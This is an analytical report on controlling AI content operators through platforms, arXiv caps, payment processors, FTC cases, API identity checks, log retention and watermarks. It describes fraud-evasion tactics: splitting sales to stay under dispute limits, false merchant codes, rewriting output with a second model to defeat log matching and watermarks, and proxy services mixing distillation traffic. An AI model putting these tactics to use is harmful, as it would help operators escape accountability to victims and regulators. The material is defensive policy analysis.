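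Some human creators say that YouTube's campaign against AI slop penalises them too. Many channels have never shown a presenter, including those that explain history over maps or play rain sounds for people trying to sleep. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports complaints that YouTube's recommendations now favour hosts on camera, so that fully human-made faceless videos lose viewers. YouTube has tested a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video feels like AI slop. Creators worry that viewers will mistake their work for AI, and Deezer's playlist figures suggest that people are poor at recognising AI music, at least.

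No public count exists of how many faceless creators lost income, and a fall in one channel's views can have many causes. But if the recommendations do favour faces, the ghost creators show why that is a bad way to find operators. Chan's companies could put a face on a video for $26. Someone who makes videos alone and stays off camera because of a stalker or a strict employer can't adapt so easily, and would lose viewers while operators hired actors.

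### What search rankings do to AI websites

A website operator doesn't need a Google account to appear in Google's search results, so Google can't check identities or close accounts. It can only lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. Since March 2024, its spam policies have prohibited "scaled content abuse", defined as producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping users. The policy applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages, so a site with thousands of useful AI-written pages can comply.

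Google said in April 2024 that its search results contained 45 percent less low-quality, unoriginal content after that spring's changes. The figure covers several ranking changes as well as the new policy, and Google didn't publish how it calculated the figure. Lily Ray, a search consultant, more recently analyzed more than 220 sites that published AI content in bulk. More than half had lost at least 30 percent of their peak search traffic, according to the marketing newsletter Foundation.

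That finding is weaker than it sounds, because any site whose traffic varies will eventually be below its peak. Ray's figures would be better evidence about the effect of Google's policy if they were compared with figures for similar sites without bulk AI content, which may also have lost visitors as search engines began answering questions directly. In the pattern Fstoppers describes, traffic grows quickly, peaks and then collapses, but the operator keeps the income from the early months. If a new domain costs $10 and the pages cost almost nothing, a site can pay for itself well before Google catches it.

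### Comparing four controls by what they take away

The table compares identity checks, volume caps, loss of monetisation and withheld payouts by changing one thing at a time in the earlier example of a replacement account. In that example, the account had 50 existing books and earned $125 a month for four months. It cost $200, including $100 for the replacement identity, so the operator made $300.

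| Control | Assumed change | Operator's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | A replacement identity costs $200 | $200 profit |
| Cap of ten titles a week | The 50 books take five weeks to upload | About $240 profit |
| Cap of two titles a month | Only eight books go up before closure | $150 loss |
| Loss of monetisation | Payments stop after two months | $50 profit |
| Withheld payouts | The platform holds earnings for three months and keeps the balance on closure | $75 loss |

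The strict cap of two books a month hurts this business the most because the business needs many titles. Opening more accounts doesn't get around the cap, since each account costs $200 and eight books earn only $50 in four months. Few human novelists finish two books a month, so the cap would hardly affect most of them, but a small press with 100 out-of-print novels would need more than four years to upload them. The cap also wouldn't stop the most successful AI bylines. The top earner that Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked needed only eight titles, which the cap would allow in four months.

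Withholding payouts works well only if the platform finds the abuse before it pays. If the account in the example lasted a year, a three-month hold would stop only $375 of its $1,500 in earnings. KDP already pays authors about 60 days after the end of the month in which a book sells, so Amazon could keep two or three months of a knockoff's royalties if it acted fast enough. YouTube pays in the month after the advertisements run, which leaves less to withhold.

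Taking away monetisation is more precise than closing a channel, because a platform can stop paying for a channel's AI music or a song's fake streams and leave everything else alone. The creator keeps the audience, so a mistake does less harm. But it has no effect on operators who get their money elsewhere. Chan's posts described clients who paid for promotion by his ghost creators, though he told Tani that his company didn't produce content for paid clients. An operator can also move the videos to another platform that pays, but that is getting harder, since Facebook has followed YouTube in refusing to pay for repetitive AI content, according to Tubefilter.

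An identity check has a modest effect on its own, but it can strengthen the other controls. If it reveals that one person controls 20 accounts, the platform can apply a single cap to all of them and hold back their earnings together.

### Two papers a month on arXiv

From 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, limits each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Rejected papers count too, but papers submitted by a co-author don't, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians.

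arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which it attributes partly to AI. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out how many papers someone using AI can reasonably submit. Volunteers screen the papers, and Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was sending in many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. Earlier measures had not stopped the growth. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, and in May arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

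The cap did not visibly reduce total submissions in its first month. They rose to a record 42,152, 4.4 percent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Over the previous year they had grown by an average of about 3.7 percent a month, from the 26,000 that Data & Society reports for September 2025.

The limit may still have done what arXiv wanted. Suppose 500 people had each been sending six papers a month. Limiting them to two would remove 2,000 papers, or 5 percent of September's total, and growth at the earlier rate would make up for that in about six weeks. Moderators would see far fewer papers from the heaviest submitters even as the total kept rising. Checking whether this happened would require arXiv to publish how many people submitted one, two or more papers before and after the change. A single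 month is also too short to judge by, since some authors may have held papers back in September or hurried to use their new allowance in October.

Research teams can also get round the cap easily by having different co-authors submit their papers, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do. A team of five could then submit ten papers a month without breaking the rule. This is legitimate, because each submitter really is an author. An operator on KDP would have to buy or borrow extra identities to do the same.

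arXiv also differs from Amazon in paying its authors nothing, so its experience can't show how a cap affects someone who publishes for money. A researcher who has to hold back a third paper until next month loses little. An operator whose books each bring in $2.50 a month depends on getting hundreds of them on sale before the account closes.

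## Payment controls and the evidence from spam

An operator who is paid through an independent website instead of Amazon or YouTube still needs a bank that will let the site accept cards. If only a few banks will do this for dishonest sellers, those banks could put such a seller out of business without learning the seller's real name. The best evidence on whether sellers depend on so few banks comes from researchers who, between 2010 and 2012, ordered goods advertised in spam.

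### From the buyer's card to the seller's account

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how a card payment works. Suppose someone buys a $15 mug from an independent web shop called Foxglove Prints. The shop sends the card number and the price to its acquiring bank, which forwards the request through a network such as Visa to the issuing bank, which gave the buyer the card. The issuing bank can look at the buyer's balance, the country and a four-digit code for the shop's type of business. If it approves the payment, it sets the $15 aside and transfers it later in a batch, often within a day. The acquiring bank pays the shop after taking its fees.

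Many shops never deal directly with the acquiring bank. A payment processor may sign them up and handle transactions on the bank's behalf. Some processors are payment facilitators, which run many small merchants' sales through one master account and pay each merchant its share.

If a buyer disputes a charge and this leads to a chargeback, the acquiring bank has to return the money and recover it from the shop. If the shop has disappeared, the bank bears the loss, so it has its own financial reason to find out whom it is dealing with. McCoy and colleagues report that providers commonly hold back 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A shop with sales of $100,000 a month could have up to $60,000 held back, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account.

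### What a processor has to check

The card networks require banks and processors to investigate merchants before accepting them. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed against the processor Nuvei, banks and processors must establish who the merchant and its principals are, where the business is, what it sells, how it markets those products and how many sales it expects.

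Banks and payment processors must also search MATCH, Mastercard's shared list of terminated merchants. A bank or processor that drops a merchant for fraud, excessive chargebacks or certain other reasons has to add it to the list, and others routinely reject applicants they find there. A bank can therefore see that another bank has banned a seller, whereas Amazon and Spotify don't share this information with each other. A merchant listed by mistake may be unable to take cards anywhere, and Mastercard generally keeps entries for five years.

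After accepting a merchant, the processor has to watch its sales. Until April 2025, Visa's main program for monitoring disputes applied to merchants with both at least 100 disputes in a month and a dispute rate above about 1 percent. A merchant could escape it by splitting sales across several accounts. If a shop makes 10,000 sales a month and buyers dispute 3 percent of them, it has 300 disputes. If it spreads those sales evenly over four accounts, each has 75 disputes, which is below the limit even though the rate is still 3 percent. The industry calls this "load balancing", and the card networks forbid it.

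Chargebacks help identify shops that cheat their customers, but they are a poor way to identify shops that copy other people's work. A buyer who likes a mug with a copied drawing of a fox has no reason to dispute the charge. The illustrator does have a reason, but she can't ask for a chargeback because she didn't pay for the mug.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed spam from the link in an email to the delivery of the goods. They collected nearly a billion links from August to October 2010 and kept those leading to shops that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or counterfeit software. They traced these shops to 45 "affiliate programs". A program supplied the shop design, the goods and the card processing, and independent spammers brought in customers for a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each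 sale.

The researchers then tried to buy from the major programs. They used a new prepaid Visa card for each purchase, and the card issuer gave them transaction records that identified the acquiring bank. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorised and 56 settled. The researchers counted only 13 acquiring banks behind the 76 authorised purchases, although their list names 14. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, served the programs behind more than 95 percent of the spam for these goods.

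That percentage measures spam, not sales, so a program that sent a lot of spam but sold little would count for more than one that sent less and sold a lot. The estimate also assumes that all of a program's shops used the same bank, which was true of the researchers' own purchases with two exceptions.

High concentration doesn't by itself prove that sellers are dependent. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40 percent of the domain names in the same spam, but spammers could buy replacements elsewhere for less than a dollar each. Merchant accounts were harder to replace. Levchenko and colleagues found no provider that would open one in less than five days, and an account directly with a bank could take weeks.

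The researchers kept ordering for another four months to see whether the programs changed banks. Many stayed with the same bank and others switched, but only one new bank appeared. Few banks seemed willing to knowingly take this business. But hardly anyone had yet tried to make those banks stop, so the study could not show what the programs would do if they lost their accounts.

### What happened when brand owners complained

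Brand owners soon tested this approach. In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on online medicines and counterfeits and raised the fines for banks that broke them. A software company could now buy a counterfeit copy of its product and send the evidence to the card network. The network would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the merchant or face a fine. The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade group, set up a shared portal, later known as RogueBlock, for its members' complaints. The coalition has since reported that more than 5,000 merchant accounts were terminated through the scheme.

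A count of terminated accounts doesn't show how many sellers stopped selling. McCoy and colleagues could examine this more closely because they bought repeatedly from the same programs over two years. They tried to place 676 orders with 40 programs, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, and 429 orders succeeded. Brand owners and financial companies also told them when many of the complaints were made and which accounts they targeted.

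The study tracked merchant descriptors, the lines of text that identify a seller on a card statement. Each descriptor corresponded to one merchant account. When a descriptor stopped appearing, the researchers checked what happened to their next purchases from that program. Complaints had targeted 48 of these descriptors but not the other 185.

| Outcome after the descriptor disappeared | No complaint (185) | Complaint (48) |
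|---|---|---|
| Program used another account at the same bank | 36 percent | 10 percent |
| Program used an account at a different bank | 45 percent | 69 percent |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18 percent | 21 percent |

Of the programs that drew a complaint, 69 percent moved to a different bank, but these sellers moved often anyway, and 45 percent of programs without a complaint also changed banks. The share of programs from which the researchers could no longer buy anything was barely higher with a complaint than without one.

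The overall figures combine two trades with different results. For medicines, purchases stopped succeeding after 4 of the 32 descriptors with complaints (13 percent), compared with 18 percent of those without. For software, they stopped after 6 of the 16 with complaints (38 percent), also compared with 18 percent of those without. If complaints had made no difference, about three of the 16 software descriptors would have ended this way. Six or more would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the table alone is weak evidence that complaints drove software sellers out.

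Failed purchases are also an imperfect sign that a seller has closed, because some programs had learned to recognise investigators and refused their orders while still serving ordinary customers. But the table can understate the effect of repeated complaints, since a program that loses five accounts in a row and then gives up counts as four moves and one closure.

Other evidence suggests that this is roughly what happened to the software sellers. One large software company complained about every program it could find and pursued each new account the programs opened. In late November 2011, the operators of a program called OEMPay told their spammers that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. A member of a Russian-speaking forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, someone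 reported that all such programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because any bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect a complaint almost immediately.

Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the sellers had more money. A program called PharmCash had one account in Mauritius and another in Georgia when complaints arrived in November 2011. Both accounts disappeared within two months, and PharmCash opened a new one at each of the same banks. After another round of complaints, it moved to two banks in China. With each move, it lost sales while it had no working account, and probably also lost the money that the old bank had held back. McCoy and colleagues put such losses at more than $1 million in many cases.

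### How sellers kept taking cards

The surviving programs tried to stop investigators from completing a purchase, because investigators needed one to connect a shop to its bank. Fourteen medicine programs telephoned customers to confirm orders. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence or sold only to existing customers. These checks drove away real buyers too. One spammer said only about 10 percent of his customers' orders were now going through.

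Two programs that sold counterfeit software found a simpler way to keep their accounts: they removed the complaining company's products and kept selling counterfeits of other companies' products. The complaint then had no basis, because only a brand's owner could complain that a shop had no permission to sell it. An AI content business could do the same by taking down the fox mug and leaving up copies of other illustrators' work. A large software company can afford to buy from dozens of shops and track them as they change banks, but few illustrators can.

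Medicine sellers also lied about what they sold. In 2010, nearly 90 percent of the medicine transactions had the correct business code. After Visa singled out those codes as high-risk, almost half of the transactions over the study's last eight months had a false code, such as cosmetics or groceries. In the last two months, the share was closer to 70 percent. One program that sold software ran its sales through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. These arrangements let sellers keep taking payments but were easier to shut down, because a false code breaks the card network's rules whatever the seller is selling, and anyone can report it.

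Some programs replaced cards with Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin. By all accounts, this failed for the software sellers because most of their customers wanted to pay by card. That was in 2012, and buyers have more ways to pay now. But the dependence the study found came from buyers' habits as much as from the number of banks, and a shop selling $15 mugs to the public would probably still lose most of its customers if it stopped taking cards.

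### Paddle and Nuvei

Two recent US cases concern payment processors that allegedly helped dishonest merchants stay in the card system. Neither involves AI content. The merchants ran tech-support schemes, which show people false virus warnings and charge them for unnecessary repairs.

Paddle, a British company, acts as a "merchant of record". It presents itself as the seller of software that other companies make and runs their sales through its own merchant accounts. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *The FTC Gives the Merchant of Record Model a Paddling* (2025) that this model is increasingly popular with digital marketplaces but is a grey area under the card networks' rules.

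The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that Paddle processed more than $11 million for a scheme called PC Vark from 2017 to 2019. To open a Paddle account, a seller filled in a short online form and, if asked, passed an identity check that took a few minutes. In 2011, Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find anyone who would provide an account in under five days. A cheap, quick account helps an honest programmer with one product to sell, but it also makes it much easier to replace an account that has been closed.

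PC Vark's operators allegedly opened at least nine more accounts under other names. Paddle knew that the accounts were connected, which a platform with 20 straw accounts often fails to discover, but it didn't close them. Buyers disputed more than 1 percent of PC Vark's sales in 16 of the 17 months that the complaint covers.

Pooling sales from thousands of companies made this rate harder for the card networks to see. If buyers dispute 3 percent of a scheme's 10,000 sales and 0.2 percent of the other 90,000 in the pool, the pool has 480 disputes, a rate of under 0.5 percent. According to the complaint, Paddle's chief executive told the board in 2018 that, for this reason, it "can absorb the higher chargeback rate." When Paddle dropped PC Vark, it did not report the termination to anyone and arranged to earn a fee for referring the business to another processor.

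Paddle agreed to pay $5 million and accepted a permanent ban on processing payments for tech-support telemarketers (FTC, 2025). The company called the schemes' alleged behaviour "abhorrent" and said the case concerned two of the more than 6,000 companies it served, both taken on more than five years earlier (PYMNTS, *Paddle to Pay $5 Million to Settle FTC Allegations*).

The FTC says PC Vark had merchant accounts at Nuvei, a Canadian payment processor, by late 2020. Its 2026 complaint is mainly about a larger scheme, Reimage, for which Nuvei allegedly processed over $30 million between 2017 and 2023. Reimage's application named a paid nominee director in Cyprus as the owner and gave the address of a company-formation firm on the Isle of Man. The people who ran Reimage worked in Israel, in the same building as some of Nuvei's staff, and one Nuvei executive remarked that there was only "one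 floor between us and them".

In early 2020, Microsoft made a test purchase from Reimage and reported the false virus warnings to Visa, which passed the report to Nuvei. Nuvei's risk staff called the findings "very bad", and its global head of risk advised dropping the merchant. The chief operating officer allegedly replied that they knew Reimage and its owner, and Nuvei kept the account. Visa fined Nuvei €25,000, which Nuvei deducted from Reimage's sales. Nuvei then processed more than $9.5 million for Reimage before the scheme shut down.

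Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million, and the proposed order bans it from serving tech-support telemarketers, according to the FTC. Both companies settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, better identity checks would have achieved little, because Nuvei knew who was behind the nominee and made money by keeping the account open.

MATCH, the list of terminated merchants, has the same weakness. In another case, the FTC alleges that a processor called Cliq handled hundreds of millions of dollars for at least three merchants on the list, according to the National Law Review. The *Order Granting FTC Sanctions* describes an earlier court order that barred the company from processing payments for merchants listed for fraud or excessive chargebacks, and from helping clients spread their sales across accounts.

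### How much a processor should have to know

The two FTC commissioners who approved the Nuvei case used it to explain when a payment processor should be liable. Their *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026) starts from the law against unfair business practices. A practice breaks that law only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

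Even a careful processor will eventually serve a fraudulent merchant if it accepts new, unproven ones. Ferguson and Meador argue that if this alone made processors liable, they would keep only their safest customers, and small honest businesses would lose the ability to accept cards. They conclude that the FTC must prove that the processor knew of the wrongdoing, should have known or deliberately avoided finding out. The FTC had never formally taken this position, although it says it had always had evidence of knowledge in such cases.

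A processor can't protect itself by skipping the checks that card networks require, because the commissioners would treat it as knowing whatever those checks would have revealed. In practice this resembles the duty Kraakman favoured for gatekeepers, which was to take reasonable steps to monitor. When a fraud gets past a careful processor, only the fraudster is at fault, so the victims have no remedy from the processor, and the fraudster may be impossible to find.

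It is also unclear whether the penalties are large enough to deter processors. McCoy and colleagues reported that processors specialising in risky merchants might charge 10 percent or more. At 10 percent, a processor would earn $3 million on $30 million in sales. If it expected a $4.85 million settlement whenever regulators caught it, it would still profit unless the chance of being caught was above about 60 percent. Legal costs and the restrictions in the order make the real penalty larger than the settlement.

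The knowledge standard would be harder to apply to copied content than to Reimage. Microsoft could show that the virus warnings were false by running its own software on a clean computer. An illustrator who writes to a processor about a copied fox can show that the pictures look alike, but the processor can't easily tell who drew theirs first. If an accusation counted as knowledge, a false one could close an honest shop. Media Nov used YouTube's system to get Samantha Shokin's video removed by making a claim against her recording, and a processor has less experience than YouTube in judging such disputes.

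### Lawful work under payment pressure

Card companies also restrict things that are legal. Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, lost its card processor in May 2025 because the processor didn't want to support AI-generated sexual content. Civitai had already tightened its rules to try to avoid this. Some users had been sharing models for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and that month the site banned models that imitate real people. So payment pressure probably helped curb a serious abuse, but losing card payments also affected people who used the site for landscapes or cartoons.

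In July 2025, Valve, the company behind the game store Steam, banned games that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many sexual games. About a week later, the smaller store itch.io hid everything marked as adult from its search pages while it reviewed what it could keep. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had been urging payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about rape and incest. The works itch.io hid included lawful ones that had nothing to do with rape or incest.

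Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to the processors and their banks, and that the processors had then cited Mastercard's rule against sales that could damage its brand. Each company could say that another was responsible. A developer whose game had disappeared from search had no contract with most of these companies and nobody to appeal to.

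The American dispute over Operation Choke Point raised a similar problem with governments. In 2013, the Department of Justice began investigating banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants, especially online lenders. A banking regulator had published a list of merchant types associated with higher risk that included lawful firearms and tobacco sellers alongside get-rich-quick schemes. Critics in Congress and the affected industries said officials were frightening banks into dropping legal businesses. The department's defenders said it was going after banks that ignored clear signs of fraud, and an internal review in 2015 found no evidence that its lawyers had improperly targeted lawful lenders. The regulator withdrew its list in 2014, and the department declared the operation over in 2017.

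Both sides could be partly right, because a bank may drop a lawful customer without being ordered to if answering officials' questions would cost more than the account earns. Ferguson and Meador's knowledge standard reduces this problem by making liability depend on evidence about a particular merchant, but it doesn't restrain a card network that wants to protect its brand. In August 2025, President Trump ordered bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" to push banks away from lawful customers, but the order doesn't change the networks' own rules.

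An AI content business could easily fall into such a category. A bank that found AI publishers troublesome could refuse all of them, including Future Fiction Press, which tells its readers that its novels are AI-generated. An operator who ran the same kind of business but described it as an ordinary bookshop might keep their account.

### Operators without a merchant account

All of these controls act on whoever holds the merchant account, and many AI content businesses don't have one. Coral Hart, for example, gets her royalties from Amazon, so she doesn't need to deal with an acquiring bank. Neither do operators who are paid by a music distributor, YouTube or an advertising company.

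Most of the spammers in the two studies were in a similar position. They had no merchant accounts for those sales, and the affiliate programs paid their commissions through online payment services. When the affiliate programs that sold software lost their banks, the spammers who worked for them lost that income too, though nobody had identified them. Closing those programs' accounts did no harm to honest sellers because the programs sold little except counterfeits. No bank would close Amazon's merchant account over knockoff novels, and doing so would stop the sale of millions of legitimate books.

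A card network could still press Amazon to change its rules, as processors pressed Steam. Amazon would then have to decide which books to remove using the same imperfect evidence it has now, and it would have a reason to remove doubtful ones in bulk.

Payment controls are therefore most useful against operators who sell directly, such as a web shop full of copied designs or a subscription site that charges for machine-written courses. Even there, an operator can sign up with a merchant of record in minutes and sell through its account, as PC Vark did. To close that route, the merchant of record would have to connect new applicants to accounts it has already closed, and report those accounts to MATCH so that the next company can make the same connection.

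## Know-your-customer rules for AI model access

Model providers deal with operators earlier than marketplaces and banks do, while the operators are still generating what they will sell. If providers had to identify their customers, a victim might be able to find out who made a knockoff even when the shop selling it doesn't reveal who runs it. But someone would first have to trace the knockoff to an account at a provider, and then find the person using that account.

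### API keys, billing accounts and verified customers

Developers usually reach a hosted model through an API, a connection that lets their software send prompts and receive responses. Each request includes an API key, a long secret code. The key shows only that the sender has the code. Maya, the student with the straw account, could text hers to an operator.

An API key belongs to a billing account, which includes contact details and a payment method. A bank card can usually be traced to a person, though a prepaid card may not be. A verified organisation has also shown the provider a passport or a company's registration details. Full know-your-customer (KYC) rules, like those for banks, would also require the provider to ask what the customer wants the model for, judge the risk, and keep checking that the customer's use matches the answer.

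*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services had documented by May 2026. All four can connect a request to an account, but Ansari classes this as account identity and request tracing, not full KYC. The review also rates how well such tracing would work against adversaries ranging in skill from ordinary users to states that run their own models. Of the six situations where tracing is relevant, Ansari rates it adequate in two, partly adequate in two and inadequate in two.

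### What the providers check now

OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API in April 2025, initially requiring it for some of its newest models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks, and a product may require either or both. The identity check requires a person to show an original government ID and possibly take a selfie. The business check requires a company to give its legal name and address, possibly a tax or registration number, and information about what it does or how it plans to use OpenAI. OpenAI may compare the answers with official records and screen the company for risk, so this check is fairly close to KYC.

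Each person can verify only one account or organisation, a limit that resembles the once-only names Friedman and Resnick proposed. An operator who wants 20 verified accounts therefore needs 20 people. But customers who fail the check keep the access they already had. Outside the API, OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for a government ID to confirm they are eligible for its services.

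Anthropic began checking IDs in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* limits the checks to "a few use cases". Users may have to show an ID and take a selfie when they try certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. In June, Anthropic described checks only on individuals, but by August it had added checks on businesses.

A new privacy policy that took effect on 8 July lets Anthropic ask users for an ID and a template of their face. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a company spokesperson said these checks applied to a small subset of accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave their holders a way to appeal. The help page describes a broader use, which also includes access to certain capabilities.

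Google and AWS sell access to other companies' models, including Claude, alongside their own. Ansari reports that AWS identifies customers through its general login system and can log their requests. Google Cloud keeps similar logs, though customers have to switch some of them on. A company can use these records to find out which of its employees sent a prompt, but an outsider can learn only which account a login belongs to.

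Ordinary writing is therefore mostly exempt. Coral Hart could probably generate romance novels with Claude for years without showing Anthropic identification, unless she wanted a restricted capability or her account looked suspicious.

### How a victim would trace a knockoff

Suppose a novelist finds a machine-written knockoff of her latest thriller on Amazon. She has the knockoff but doesn't know which model wrote it, so she may have to approach several providers.

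Each provider stores prompts and responses by account and time, without book titles. To find the account used to write a book, it has to search the responses for text that also appears in the book, such as a distinctive run of 12 words.

Light editing wouldn't prevent a match. If the operator changed one word in 20 at random, a given run of 12 words would survive intact about 54 percent of the time. A 90,000-word book divides into 7,500 such runs, so about 4,000 would still match. Rewriting the whole book with a second model would work much better for the operator, because the first provider's logs would contain the plot in different words and only the second provider would have the published text. For a picture or a song, the provider would need the file itself, or a digital fingerprint that still matches after someone crops or compresses the copy.

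Providers also have good reason to refuse such searches. Someone who wants to unmask an anonymous critic could submit the critic's blog post and ask which account produced it. A careful provider would probably insist on a court order, but it may delete the logs before a court issues one.

### A knockoff found six months later

Suppose the operator generated the thriller on 1 March and the novelist found it on 1 September, 184 days later. The table applies the retention periods that Ansari gives for the logs OpenAI and Google use to look for abuse.

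| Arrangement | Logs kept for | Gone by | Days before she found the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | 30 days | 31 March | 154 |
| Google, certain advanced models | 60 days | 30 April | 124 |
| Google, standard | 90 days | 30 May | 94 |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Not kept | 1 March | 184 |

She is at least three months too late in every case. Even if she had found the book on 20 March, she would have had only 11 days to work out that it came from OpenAI and get the company to preserve the evidence. Some business customers can choose zero data retention, which leaves nothing to preserve.

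Other copies may survive, but the operator might control the best evidence. Chats in a ChatGPT user's history stay there until the user deletes them, which an operator who expects trouble can do quickly. Google lets business customers log full requests and responses for some models, but writes the logs to a database the customer owns.

Providers usually keep billing records longer, but these show only how much text a customer generated, not its content. A 90,000-word book comes to roughly 120,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. If a provider has a million customers and 2 percent of them generated at least that much in March, the novelist has 20,000 suspects. The records are more useful once she has a name from another source, such as Amazon, because they can show whether that person was using the model at the right time.

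If providers kept everything for a year or more, they would be storing everyone's prompts, including questions about illness, debt and divorce, in case someone later complained about a book. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. A month of someone's chatbot conversations also reveals much more than a bank's record of a $50 transfer.

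### What watermarks and provenance data add

A watermark could outlast the logs because it is part of the output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a method for text. Before the model picks each token, software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into random-looking "green" and "red" lists, then nudges the model towards green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows how the software makes the lists can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

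If the lists are of equal size, unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts. A whole novel gives the detector far more tokens to count.

The novelist could use this kind of watermark to identify which provider to approach, but not which customer made the book. To make the customer traceable, the provider would have to use a different pattern for each account. A code of 32 yes-or-no signals is enough to distinguish more than four billion accounts. The novelist could then trace the book years later, as long as the provider still had a record of who held the account.

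The watermark would also put a hidden customer number into everything people write with a model's help, including a whistleblower's letter that a chatbot only tidied up. An operator could weaken or remove the watermark by having another model rewrite the text.

Provenance data is a signed record, attached to a file, of which tool made it and sometimes how it was edited. OpenAI and other companies add such records to images. The signature makes it hard to alter the record unnoticed, but a screenshot doesn't include the record, and many websites remove it from uploaded pictures. The record usually names the tool but not the user. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output so that software can recognise it, but the marking doesn't have to identify the customer.

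### Apps and resellers between the operator and the provider

Many people use a model through somebody else's software. Suppose the operator wrote the thriller with a novel-writing app that has 5,000 users and sends all their requests to Claude under its own API key. Anthropic's logs would lead to the app's developer. Only the developer could identify which user asked for a thriller, and it may have only an email address for that user. If the developer buys access to Claude through a cloud company, the novelist has one more business to deal with, and the businesses may delete their records on different schedules.

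An app can help by including a code unique to the user in each request. OpenAI asks developers to do this so that it can single out one abusive user without cutting off the whole app. But only the app can match the code to a customer.

Some resellers exist to hide their customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly trained their own models on the responses, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so companies there turn to proxy services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

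The campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. The large proxy service also mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers to make it harder to spot. An AI content business could easily be one of those customers. Anthropic's logs would then lead to a fraudulent account that the operator shared with strangers. A proxy service that sells concealment also has little reason to keep good records.

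Anthropic says it still identified the company behind each campaign with high confidence. It compared IP addresses, technical details of the requests and other signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic traced them to specific researchers, and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. So a provider can sometimes find who controls an account whose registration is false, much as YouTube can find a network of channels with different owners.

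This traffic was easier to detect because it was unusual. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skills. Someone who generates four romance novels a week would stand out less, since they look like an enthusiastic novelist.

Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. It also shares technical signs of these attacks with other AI companies and cloud providers. This is partly similar to banks' shared list of terminated merchants, though it covers distillation rather than knockoffs.

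### Why Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

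The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer because the export restrictions took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned the next day.

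Anthropic had been checking some users' IDs for about two months by then, but only for a few uses. Even checking everyone's ID might not have been enough to establish their nationality, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't state it. And when a company buys access for its staff, Anthropic may know the company but not who is using the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

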